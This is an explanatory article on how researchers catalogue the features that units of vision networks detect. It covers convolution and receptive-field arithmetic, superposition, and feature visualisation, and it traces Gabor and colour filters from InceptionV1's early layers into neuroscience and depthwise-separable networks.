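# Feature catalogues in vision models: detectors for edges, curves, eyes and faces

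## How a vision network works and how its units are studied

A vision network is a program that takes an image and outputs a judgement about it, most often the name of the thing in the picture. Engineers set up a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and an automatic procedure tunes the weights until the answers are mostly right, so nobody writes the rules the network follows. The finished network works well, but reading its weights reveals almost nothing about how it works.

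One way to understand a vision network is to study its units. A network contains thousands of them, and many respond to things a person can name, such as a colour contrast, a curve in one orientation, an eye or a dog's head. A feature catalogue lists these units and labels each one. The most thorough catalogue describes InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers and their academic colleagues built in 2014. To judge its labels, readers need to know what a unit computes and how researchers arrive at a label.

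### From pixels to units

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers. InceptionV1 uses images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers in all.

The basic operation on this grid is the convolution. A filter, which is a small square of weights, covers one patch of the image. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. It then slides the filter along and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the whole image. Suppose the filter is three by three, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The sum is 0 over a flat grey patch. If the patch has dark pixels of value 10 on the left and bright pixels of value 200 on the right, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. This filter therefore detects vertical edges with the bright side on the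 right. The mirror image of that patch gives −570, which the next step sets to 0, as it does all negative numbers.

That next step is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, write as relu(x) = max(x, 0). Without a nonlinear function like this between them, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single larger convolution, and the extra layers would add nothing.

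The result is a new grid of numbers, a channel. Each layer applies many filters side by side and produces many channels, and every filter in the next layer spans all the channels below it. For channel *z* at position (*x*, *y*):

$$a_z(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_z+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} W_{z,c}(i,j)\,h_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

Here *h* is the output of the layer below, *c* runs over its channels, *W* holds the learned weights and *b* is a learned constant. Researchers call a channel a unit or a neuron, and the number *a* is its activation at that position. A max-pooling step between some layers keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid.

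A unit in the first layer depends on a few pixels. A unit in the second layer depends on a few first-layer positions, each of which covers a few pixels, and so the region of the image that can affect a unit grows with depth. This region is the unit's receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives its width for a chain of *L* layers with filter widths *k* and step sizes *s*:

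$$r = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

The formula for a unit's receptive field gives the largest area of the image that can affect the unit, but most of the influence comes from the middle of that area. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* by counting the paths from each input pixel to the unit. In a one-dimensional stack of four layers with filters two pixels wide, five input pixels can reach a given output, by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths. With more layers, these counts approach a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers. The proofs cover simplified networks, and training widens the effective field, but a unit with a theoretical field of 90 pixels probably depends mainly on a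 much smaller area.

### What training asks for

The weights start out random. The training algorithm runs the network on a labelled photograph, compares the output with the label, and computes the derivative of the error with respect to each weight, which indicates whether a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with more photographs. Backpropagation is the method of computing these derivatives, working backwards from the output to the first layer.

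InceptionV1 was trained on about 1.2 million labelled images from the ImageNet contest, in 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds. Each label only names a category, such as "Siberian husky." No label marks an edge, a curve or an eye, and nothing in the training error rewards a unit for responding to one. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) write in *Curve Detectors*, "It's not like we optimized these neurons to be curve detectors!" Units that detect such features developed because they somehow helped the network tell the categories apart.

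### InceptionV1 and its layers

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the network, which won that year's ImageNet contest under the name GoogLeNet. The winning entry combined the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image, and its top five guesses left out the correct label for 6.67% of images. With a single network and a single crop, the error rate was 10.07%.

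The network begins with three ordinary convolutions, followed by nine "Inception modules". Each module applies filters one, three and five positions wide, plus a pooling branch, to the same input in parallel and then concatenates the resulting channels. To save computation, a one-by-one convolution reduces the number of channels before the wider filters. Anyone reading the weights later has to account for this bottleneck.

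The names in the table are the ones catalogue-makers use. The receptive fields were calculated with the formula above, using the sizes that Szegedy and colleagues published and following the widest branch.

| Layer | Grid of positions | Units | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 59 |
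| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 91 |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 171 |
| mixed4b to mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 512, 512, 528, 832 | whole image |
| mixed5a, mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 832, 1,024 | whole image |

A label like "4e:55" means unit 55 of layer mixed4e. The patch sizes in the table also limit which labels are plausible. A conv2d2 unit receives input from a patch only 19 pixels wide, so it can't detect a face that fills the picture.

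### Vision transformers

Most later networks in this field use a different design, the vision transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A ViT cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers (768 in the "Base" model). An image 224 pixels square gives 196 patches. Each of the Base model's 12 layers has an attention step, which lets every patch take in information from every other patch, followed by a small two-layer network, the MLP, which processes each patch separately. Each step adds its result to the patch's list instead of replacing it. Because of attention, the receptive field is the whole image from the first layer on. A convolutional network has locality built into every layer, but a ViT mostly has to learn how the patches are arranged in two dimensions. If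 small, local features still come first in a ViT, the architecture alone doesn't explain why.

### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and a detector is a unit, or some other carrier of a feature, that responds selectively to a property people can name. Detectors often come in families, such as a dozen units in one layer that each detect the same curve in a different orientation. It is hard to define "feature" more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered "any function of the input", which is far too broad, and "anything a human understands", which excludes properties humans have not thought of yet. They tentatively settled on a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

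A feature can correspond to a weighted mixture of units as well as to a single unit. The activations of all 480 units of mixed3b at one position define a point in a space with 480 axes, one per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted mixture of units, and a single unit is the direction along one axis. Elhage and colleagues point out that the ReLU acts on each axis separately, which gives features some reason to line up with units. A transformer applies no such step to its running list of numbers (the residual stream), so there is no reason to expect the individual axes there to be meaningful. The evidence from InceptionV1 fits this loosely. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported that random directions often looked interpretable too, but less often than single units did.

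Some units clearly respond to more than one kind of thing, and these are called polysemantic. Unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) checked whether a subtle common property explained these responses and found none; the unit responds separately to whiskers and to shiny car bodies.

The leading explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than the layer has units. Give each feature *i* a direction *W*ᵢ of length one, and let the layer hold the sum of the active ones, each scaled by its strength *x*ᵢ. Reading feature *i* back out then gives

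$$W_i\cdot\sum_j x_jW_j \;=\; x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}x_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)$$

The last term is interference from the other features. It is zero if all the feature directions are at right angles to each other, but a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* such directions. The number of available directions grows exponentially with *n* if they only need to be *nearly* at right angles. This adds a little noise, which is low when features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most images. Two features that never occur together never interfere, and a ReLU can remove the small interference that remains.

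Elhage and colleagues showed this in a network small enough to inspect completely. It had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. On this account, the more common a feature is, the more likely it is to have its own direction instead of sharing one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also makes this point.

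It is less clear how far this applies to real vision networks. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic units can also have causes other than superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such units arose incidentally, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activations. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes equating features with directions as at best a useful approximation. Still, the idea has changed what researchers catalogue, because it led to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary.

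### How researchers find out what a unit responds to

Cammarata and colleagues distinguish several claims within the statement "this unit detects curves": that the curve itself causes the activation, rather than something that tends to accompany curves; that the unit responds to curves of all colours, sizes and textures; and that it responds to nothing else. Researchers can test different claims with different tools.

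The simplest way to study a unit is to run a large set of photographs through the network and sort them by how strongly the unit responded. Most published figures show only the top few, which can hide other things the unit responds to. A unit might respond most strongly to eyes and weakly, but far more often, to something unrelated. Dataset examples should therefore come from the whole range of activation, from strongly negative (before the ReLU) to the maximum. These examples show how the unit responds to real images, but not which part of an image caused the response. Zeiler and Fergus found a unit whose nine strongest patches seemed to have nothing in common, until they projected the activation back onto the pixels and saw that the unit responded to the grass behind the objects.

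Feature visualisation goes at the problem from the other end and builds an image to order. Start with random noise, compute how each pixel would have to change to raise the unit's activation, change it slightly, and repeat. In general form the method searches for

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a_z(\tau(x))\big]-\lambda R(x)$$

where *a*_z is the unit's activation, at one position or summed over all of them, and τ and *R* are there to keep the image sane. Without them the method fails badly. It returns an image full of fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly and resembles nothing. *R* penalises such noise directly, for instance by charging for differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also discourages real edges. τ is a small random shift, rotation or rescaling before each step, so that only patterns which survive the disturbance get reinforced. A third option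 is a learned model of natural images, which gives the most realistic pictures and leaves one wondering whether the realism came from the unit or from the model.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly relied on randomly transforming the image. They shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They described the image by its spatial frequencies instead of adding a penalty, and rescaled those frequencies so that the optimization did not favor fine detail. They ran the optimization for 2,560 steps.

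Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, so the method provides evidence about what causes a unit to activate. But it shows only one extreme case. For example, the basic visualisation of unit 143 of mixed4a contains two eyes and downward curves, and looks like the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several images at once and rewarded them for differing from each other, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. One of the photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur. *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, 2018) describes a similar technique for producing varied images. Later researchers have tested whether people can predict a unit's behaviour from such pictures.

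Synthetic stimuli are images that the experimenter draws to vary one property while keeping everything else fixed. A plot of the activation against that property is called a tuning curve, which *High-Low Frequency Detectors* notes is a standard tool in neuroscience. For simple shapes, this is the cleanest test of how general a detector is. However, it covers only the properties the experimenter thought to vary, and it is harder to apply to complex objects such as dog heads, which take a 3D model to draw convincingly in large numbers, than to curves, which are easy to draw.

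Researchers can also study a unit by reading its weights. A small grid of weights connects each pair of units in neighbouring convolutional layers. A positive weight in the top left corner, for example, means that activity of the earlier unit up and to the left excites the later one. If the earlier units are already labelled, the weights show what the later unit detects, so a unit excited by windows above and wheels below is a car detector. A set of features together with the weights between them is called a circuit. Reading weights is the only tool that exposes the mechanism, but it inherits every error in the earlier labels. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) lists further problems. The bottlenecks in InceptionV1 more or less force researchers to multiply weights across several layers, which can make an exciting and an inhibiting influence cancel and so hide a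 strong connection. Every unit also has a long tail of small weights that nobody inspects. Polysemantic units add to the difficulty because, as Olah and colleagues observe, a connection between two units with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still lists superposition among the main obstacles to reading weights directly.

Ablation means setting a unit's activation to zero and measuring what the network then gets wrong. It shows whether the network uses the unit, but not what the unit responds to. A small drop in accuracy proves little, since another unit may do the same job. Zeiler and Fergus removed parts of their network in this way, and also hid parts of the input by sliding a grey square across photographs. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the network's top answer became "tennis ball", because the picture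 also contained a ball.

### Where the idea of a hierarchy came from

The expectation that simple features come first and complex ones later predates these networks. Around 1960, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. "Simple" cells fired for a bar or edge at one angle and in one place, while "complex" cells fired for the same angle across a range of places. Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron stacked stages modelled on these two kinds of cell, and Fergus's *Introduction to Convolutional Networks* traces Yann LeCun's convolutional networks back to it. These networks therefore resemble the early visual system partly because people designed their layers that way, although the filters themselves were learned in training.

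For a long time researchers could only look at the first layer, whose filters can be viewed directly as small colour images. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the higher layers of a close relative of AlexNet, the network with which Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had won the 2012 ImageNet contest by ten percentage points. They kept one activation, set the rest of its layer to zero, and passed the result back through reversed pooling, a ReLU and flipped filters until it reached the pixels. Layer 2 showed corners and combinations of edge and colour, layer 3 textures such as mesh, layer 4 dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 whole objects in varied poses. Features in the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, while those in the upper layers took 40 to 50. These findings rest on Zeiler and Fergus's visual judgement of a random sample of units, with nine strong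 activations for each. The researchers also checked that covering the relevant part of a photograph made the activation drop.

In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published pictures for every channel of InceptionV1 from mixed3a upwards. *Feature Visualization — Appendix* describes local textures in mixed3a and mixed3b, dog eyes and bookshelves in mixed4a, and wheels and palm trees in mixed4c. From mixed4d on, more units respond to several unrelated things, and by mixed5b the pictures are "mostly nonsensical collages". The features seem to get more complex all the way up, but the pictures are easiest to interpret somewhere in the middle.

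Some researchers doubt that vision networks build up ever more abstract features. Distill, the online journal that published most of the InceptionV1 catalogue, acknowledged that this scepticism was growing. Olah and colleagues describe a rival view in the literature, that networks rely mainly on texture and local patterns. On this view, a supposed object detector may be a texture detector that happens to correlate with the object, and nine photographs of dogs aren't enough to show whether a unit detects dogs or a texture that correlates with them.

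## Edge and colour filters in the first layers

When displayed as small colour pictures, most first-layer filters in nearly every trained convolutional network look like either Gabor filters or colour-contrast filters. Gabor filters, named after the physicist Dennis Gabor, show a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the border. Colour-contrast filters show one colour against its near opposite, such as blue against yellow. AlexNet learned both kinds in 2012, and *Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) reports Gabor-like filters in the first layers of much newer networks.

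### The two kinds of filter

A Gabor filter is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped envelope. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* uses this form to imitate cells in the visual cortex:

$$g(x,y)=\exp\Big(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\varphi\Big)$$

$$x'=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta,\qquad y'=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta$$

The angle θ rotates the whole filter. The wavelength λ sets the distance from one light stripe to the next, so a small λ picks out fine detail. σ sets the envelope's width, and a γ below 1 stretches the envelope along the stripes. With σ = 0.56λ, for example, the stripes next to the central one have about two thirds of its strength and the ones after that about a fifth, so only three stripes are strong.

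The phase φ shifts the stripes under the envelope. At 0° a light stripe sits in the middle, and the filter responds best to a thin bright line. At 90° the middle falls on a border between light and dark, and the filter responds best to an edge. At 180° every weight has the opposite sign from its value at 0°.

A colour-contrast filter might have weights of +1 for red, +1 for green and −2 for blue at every pixel in its left half, and the same weights with the signs reversed in its right half. A grey pixel of any brightness contributes 0 because it has equal amounts of the three colours, so the filter gives 0 on an edge between black and white. It also gives 0 on an even yellow patch, because the two halves cancel. But if the left half of the patch is yellow and the right half is blue, every pixel contributes +2.

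Most of the 64 units in conv2d0, InceptionV1's first layer, are recognisably Gabor or colour-contrast filters, but they are messier than those of later networks. This is probably because the error signal from backpropagation was weak by the time it reached the first layer. InceptionV1 predates the general use of batch normalisation, which keeps activations in a steady range during training, and of Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Both make deep networks much easier to train. This explanation remains a guess, because nobody can now check what happened in the original training run.

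### Opposite pairs and complex Gabor units

The edge filter from the previous section, with the row (−1, 0, 1) repeated three times, is a very crude Gabor filter of the edge type. With dark pixels at 0 and light pixels at 1, it gives 3 on a vertical edge with the light side on the right and −3 on the reverse, which the ReLU sets to 0. A second filter with all the signs flipped responds to the reversed edge.

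| Patch | Filter | Filter after ReLU | Negative twin after ReLU | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark left, light right | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Light left, dark right | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Even grey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gabor filters almost always come in such pairs, in InceptionV1 and in other networks. Filters in the next layer, conv2d1, are only one position wide, so each unit has a single weight for each conv2d0 channel and can do little except add channels up. Some units have positive weights on several Gabor channels of similar orientation, including both members of opposite pairs. These "complex Gabor" units respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark.

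One pair of filters doesn't respond equally to a pattern at every position. As a striped pattern with the filter's own wavelength slides under it, the filter's output follows A cos φ, where φ here is the offset between pattern and filter. The pair's combined output is A|cos φ|, which falls to zero twice in every cycle. A second pair, shifted by a quarter of a wavelength, responds most strongly at those points. The four filters together give A(|cos φ| + |sin φ|), which stays between A and 1.41A.

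Neuroscientists had a smoother version of this sum long before anyone looked inside InceptionV1. In the energy model, which goes back to Edward Adelson and James Bergen in 1985, a cell takes two Gabor filters a quarter of a wavelength apart, squares their outputs, and adds them:

$$E=\sqrt{(g_{0^\circ}\cdot I)^2+(g_{90^\circ}\cdot I)^2}$$

Here *I* is the image patch. For the sliding stripes this gives √(A²cos²φ + A²sin²φ) = A at every offset. A network with ReLUs has no squaring step, but four rectified filters approximate this result fairly well. InceptionV1 also has three-by-three max-pooling between the two layers, which makes the response somewhat less sensitive to the edge's position.

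### Why photographs produce these filters

ImageNet's labels can't be the whole explanation, because similar filters appear without any labels. As Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, recount, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996 that natural images and a demand for sparsity were enough. Their method, sparse coding, looks for a dictionary of small patterns *D*ᵢ that can rebuild any image patch *I* from only a few of them at a time. In its usual form it minimises

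$$\Big\|I-\sum_i a_iD_i\Big\|^2+\beta\sum_i|a_i|$$

where *a*ᵢ is the amount of pattern *i* in the patch. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises using many patterns at once, and β sets the balance between the two. The dictionary that came out consisted of small oriented stripes, much like the patterns that best drive cells in the visual cortex.

Edge filters make sense because photographs contain large areas that change slowly, separated by boundaries between objects. Many pixels change together along a boundary, so one oriented pattern can describe them all, whereas describing them pixel by pixel would take dozens of terms.

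The patterns in a dictionary depend on its size, however. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (Wu, Rockwell and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a greyscale patch of 12 by 12 pixels, which holds 144 numbers. A dictionary of up to 144 patterns consists mostly of Gabor filters, while larger dictionaries also contain corners, curves, crosses and spots with a contrasting surround. It is hard to say which case InceptionV1 resembles, because its first layer has only 64 filters for patches of 147 numbers (7 × 7 pixels in three colours), but the patches overlap, so the layer outputs about five times as many numbers as the image contains.

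Sparse coding shows that Gabor filters are an efficient way to describe photographs, but it doesn't show that a classifier learns them for that reason, since InceptionV1's training has no explicit penalty on using many units. Training on natural images also doesn't always produce edge filters. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) describes an AlexNet that learned from raw colour images without human labels, and most of its first-layer filters captured only colour. Edge filters appeared when the researchers first ran the images through a Sobel filter, but that filter already detects edges.

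### Simple and complex cells in animals

The simple and complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel described in the primary visual cortex (V1) match the first two layers of InceptionV1 quite well. A simple cell behaves like a single Gabor filter followed by a ReLU, and a complex cell, which ignores phase, behaves like a complex Gabor unit.

Recent recordings suggest that these two types describe only part of V1. One team imaged 1,142 neurons in one awake macaque and 979 in another while the animals looked at thousands of black-and-white patterns. A large proportion of the neurons near the surface of V1 responded selectively to complex patterns, such as corners, curves and crosses. Wu and colleagues used these data to build models that predicted each neuron's responses. Models that started from the varied shapes of a sparse-coding dictionary did better than models that started from Gabor filters,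 and the advantage was larger for the neurons that the first team had classed as pattern-selective. One reason for caution is that 7,900 of the 9,500 patterns in the full set were complex, which made a neuron with loose preferences more likely to respond most strongly to a complex pattern.

In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate neurons recorded in macaque V1, then searched for the images that activated each imitation most strongly. These were oriented edges and gratings, as textbooks predict. Many of the neurons were also consistently suppressed most by a particular image, which differed from the preferred one in orientation, spacing or texture. This was surprising because a simple cell should be suppressed most by its preferred image shifted in phase, and a complex cell should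 have no particular image that suppresses it most.

The two results probably conflict less than they seem to. Franke and colleagues restricted this analysis to neurons that respond in a graded way to most images, whereas *Zooming In on Neural Circuits in Macaque Visual Cortex* (Tang, 2019) describes the pattern-selective neurons as responding only sparsely to natural scenes. V1 may well contain both kinds.

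*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) measured how much a neuron's preferred image can vary. For each neuron, Ding, Tran and colleagues generated 20 images that were as different from each other as possible, while a model of the neuron still predicted at least 85% of its maximum response to each. This method is close to the diverse feature visualisation that researchers use on artificial units. When the team showed the images to the same mice, the neurons reached about 75% of their response to the single best image, a little short of the prediction.

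For simulated simple cells, the 20 images were nearly identical, while for simulated complex cells they showed stripes at every phase. Most of the 10,228 real neurons fell between these extremes, and only a small subset looked like textbook complex cells. Many neurons had a two-part receptive field, in which one part required a fixed coarse pattern and the other responded to any piece of a particular fine texture. Ding and colleagues suggest that such neurons help detect object boundaries. They also found that neurons that tolerate more variation tend to receive input from neurons that tolerate less, the same order as from conv2d0 to conv2d1.

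V1 looks more like the first several layers of InceptionV1 together than like the first layer alone, since units for lines, corners and small curves appear in conv2d2.

### The same shapes in deep layers

In some networks, simple filters also appear beyond the first layers. The evidence comes from depthwise-separable networks, whose spatial filters are easy to inspect at any depth. In an ordinary convolution, each unit has a separate square of weights for every input channel, so the same weights both detect spatial patterns and mix channels. A depthwise-separable layer first slides one filter over each channel (the depthwise step), then mixes the channels at each position (the pointwise step). This cuts the number of weights from *k*²*C*² to *k*²*C* + *C*² for *C* channels and filters *k* positions wide (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025, *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*). With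 96 channels and filters seven wide, that is 13,920 weights instead of 451,584.

In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee and colleagues collected more than a million such filters from trained networks. They used a small network to compress each filter into a single number, then labelled the resulting groups by eye. Nearly all the groups resembled a spot with a contrasting surround (a narrow bell curve minus a wider one), a cross, or the first or second derivative of the spot, which looks much like a Gabor filter. These shapes appeared at every depth. The method could match 97% of the filters in one small ConvNeXt V2 network, a recent convolutional design, to one of these shapes, but only 57% in another network, ConvMixer. At the threshold they used, a filter could count as a match even if the best-fitting shape accounted for only about half of its variation.

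A later test is harder to dismiss because it measures the network's accuracy after its filters are replaced. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) started with 50 candidate shapes and repeatedly discarded the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy held up until about eight remained. They then replaced every depthwise filter in a trained network with the closest of the eight, allowing only a rescaling and a constant shift. In the largest ConvNeXt V2, replacing 49,632 filters with the eight shapes lowered ImageNet accuracy from 86.3% to 82.8% without retraining. Eight random shapes gave about 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 categories. Accuracy in the smaller Tiny version fell further, from 83.0% to 76.7%, but reached 82.7% when they trained that version from scratch with the eight shapes frozen.

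Lindeberg and colleagues sorted the eight filters into four differences between neighbouring pixels, two smoother edge filters (one horizontal, one vertical), one sharpening filter and one blur. None is a diagonal edge filter, but the network can make one by combining the horizontal and vertical edge filters. If *g*ₓ and *g*ᵧ are the derivatives of a round bell curve in the two directions, then cos θ · *g*ₓ + sin θ · *g*ᵧ is an edge filter at angle θ. A pointwise step can form this sum whenever two channels carry the same content.

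These findings bear on an older argument that deep filters are specialised. In 2014, Jason Yosinski and colleagues moved frozen layers from a network trained on man-made objects into one that then learned natural objects, and accuracy fell when they moved more than about three layers. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the depthwise filters of a ConvNeXt and saw no loss, even when they moved all of them. Accuracy stayed at 86.9% even when they filled the whole network with copies of the filters from its first three layers.

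The claim that edges come first holds for features, but not for filter shapes. An edge filter in the first layer measures where brightness changes. The same filter in a deep layer might receive a channel that responds to dogs' eyes, and it would then measure where that response rises from left to right. This second feature is far more complex although the filter has the same shape, so the extra complexity must come from the channels below and how the network mixes them.

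That would make the pointwise steps the natural place to look for specialisation, but the attempt to test this failed. When Babaiee and colleagues froze pointwise weights and trained the rest of the network around them, accuracy dropped even if the weights came from a network trained on the same images. On a set of food photographs, it fell from 87.6% to 63.6%. Since even weights learned from the same images lowered accuracy, the drop is little evidence of whether pointwise weights are specialised.

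## The catalogue of InceptionV1's first five layers

In 2020, Chris Olah's team at OpenAI examined all 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers, from conv2d0 to mixed3b, and sorted them by hand into families. The team published the catalogue in Distill as groundwork for closer studies of individual families.

In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah argued that nobody can understand the weights between units without knowing what the units detect, so the labels had to come first.

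### How the team judged each unit

The catalogue came from Olah's plan to spend at least a little time thinking about every unit in the network. The team looked at feature visualisations, dataset examples, the weights connecting a unit to the layer below, and how the layer above uses it. Readers can check the weights because the published catalogue shows the 50 units that each unit connects to most strongly in the layers before and after it.

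Some labels changed when the team used several kinds of evidence. For example, an automatic method that matches units to labelled photographs linked unit 372 of mixed3b to cats, but the team concluded that the unit detects left-oriented whiskers.

The team wrote whole articles about a few families of units, such as the curve detectors, but spent only a few minutes on many other units. A label in the catalogue may therefore rest on a full set of experiments or on a quick impression.

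The team called its families ad hoc. It suspected that some were "real", but said many others were categories of convenience or ones it had little confidence in. The best candidates for real families are those that also appear in other networks. Researchers already knew that Gabor and colour-contrast filters did, and the team was surprised to find that families in later layers did too.

In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. Eighty per cent of the 1,056 early-vision units is about 845, which leaves some 2,150 understood units among the other 9,000, or about one in four. That share could be as high as 45%, because the layers the team names contain only 5,808 units in total, and the figure of 10,000 presumably includes internal channels such as the bottlenecks.

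### From lines to object boundaries

The receptive field grows from 7 to 91 pixels over these five layers, and the families become much more varied.

| Layer | Units | Main families | Known shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrast | 85% together |
| conv2d1 | 64 | complex Gabors, colour contrast, low-frequency patterns | – |
| conv2d2 | 192 | lines, tiny curves, corners, colour contrast, colour centre-surround, textures | lines: about 25% |
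| mixed3a | 256 | curves, small circles, triangles, colour centre-surround, brightness gradients, black-and-white, high-low frequency | high-low frequency: 6% (15 units); black-and-white: 4% (9 units) |
| mixed3b | 480 | object boundaries, curve-based shapes, divots, fur, early heads, colour centre-surround | curve-based shapes: 6% (30 units) |

The 85% figure comes from Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter's account of the catalogue.

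Each conv2d2 unit receives input from a three-by-three block of positions in conv2d1, so it can combine edges from different places. A unit with positive weights for horizontal edges at three positions in a row responds most strongly to a horizontal line longer than a single Gabor filter covers. If the preferred orientation turns a little from each position to the next, the unit detects a tiny curve. If the unit combines two short lines that meet at an angle, it detects a corner.

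Besides units for lines, tiny curves and corners, the layer has units for diverging lines and one for a very small circle. Each unit also responds moderately to an incomplete version of its pattern, so a line detector responds somewhat to a small curve that touches its line.

Other conv2d2 units respond to colour and texture. A colour centre-surround unit responds to one colour in the middle of its receptive field surrounded by another. Some units detect hatching, and others detect fine or coarse texture in general. A few respond to one texture on one side and a different texture on the other.

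In mixed3a, small circle detectors combine conv2d2's tiny curves with its primitive circle detector, and the first small eye detectors form in a similar way. Triangle detectors combine lines through the centre of the receptive field with lines off to one side. The label "triangle" describes what activates these units, but later layers seldom seem to use them to find triangles. Later layers mostly use them as general detectors of several edges at once, or together with many other units to find convex boundaries.

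The units of mixed3b range from simple colour centre-surround detectors to crude detectors for very small heads. Many of the new shapes are built from curves: circles, spirals, S-shapes, divots (small dents in an outline) and "evolutes", the team's name for curves that face away from the centre. Another family detects fur that parts, like the hair on a person's head. They combine simpler fur detectors from mixed3a so that the strands converge. The team thought this family was probably specific to ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds.

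The most striking new family in mixed3b detects the boundaries of objects. These units combine several signs that one object has ended and another has begun, whereas an edge detector can also respond to edges within an object, such as those of the stripes on a shirt. Unit 345, for example, detects vertical boundaries using edges, colour contrasts, the ends of lines, and changes from fine to coarse texture. It responds to changes in colour and texture largely regardless of which side has which.

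### Black-and-white detectors

Up to conv2d2, colour units compare a colour with its near opposite. In mixed3a, some units compare colour with the absence of colour, and nine of them form a family of black-and-white detectors. Greyscale photographs may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others, which would make these detectors useful to a classifier. A later unit detects black-and-white portraits.

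The circuit is simple. Almost all of the unit's large weights are negative, and they come from colour detectors in the layer below. In logical terms, the unit computes

$$\text{NOT}\,(\text{colour}_1\ \text{OR}\ \text{colour}_2\ \text{OR}\ \dots)$$

An ordinary unit with a ReLU can approximate this. Let *c*ᵢ be the activations of the colour detectors, and give the unit a positive constant *b* and the same negative weight −*w* on each of them:

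$$a=\max\Big(0,\;b-w\sum_i c_i\Big)$$

With *b* = 1 and *w* = 2, the unit gives 1 on a grey patch, where every colour detector gives 0. If any one detector reaches 0.5, the unit gives max(0, 1 − 2 × 0.5) = 0. Any colour can switch the unit off, which is the OR, and the minus sign supplies the NOT. Unlike true logic, the circuit is graded, so a faint tint with an activation of 0.1 only lowers the output to 0.8.

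The negative weights alone could never activate the unit, so the constant or smaller positive weights must do so. The logical formula summarizes only the large weights.

### High-low frequency detectors

Fifteen units in mixed3a were harder to expect than the curve and line detectors. They respond when a fine pattern fills one side of their receptive field and a coarse or smooth pattern fills the other. They are called high-low frequency detectors, after spatial frequency, which is the rate at which brightness changes across an image. A mesh has high spatial frequency, and a blurred background has low spatial frequency.

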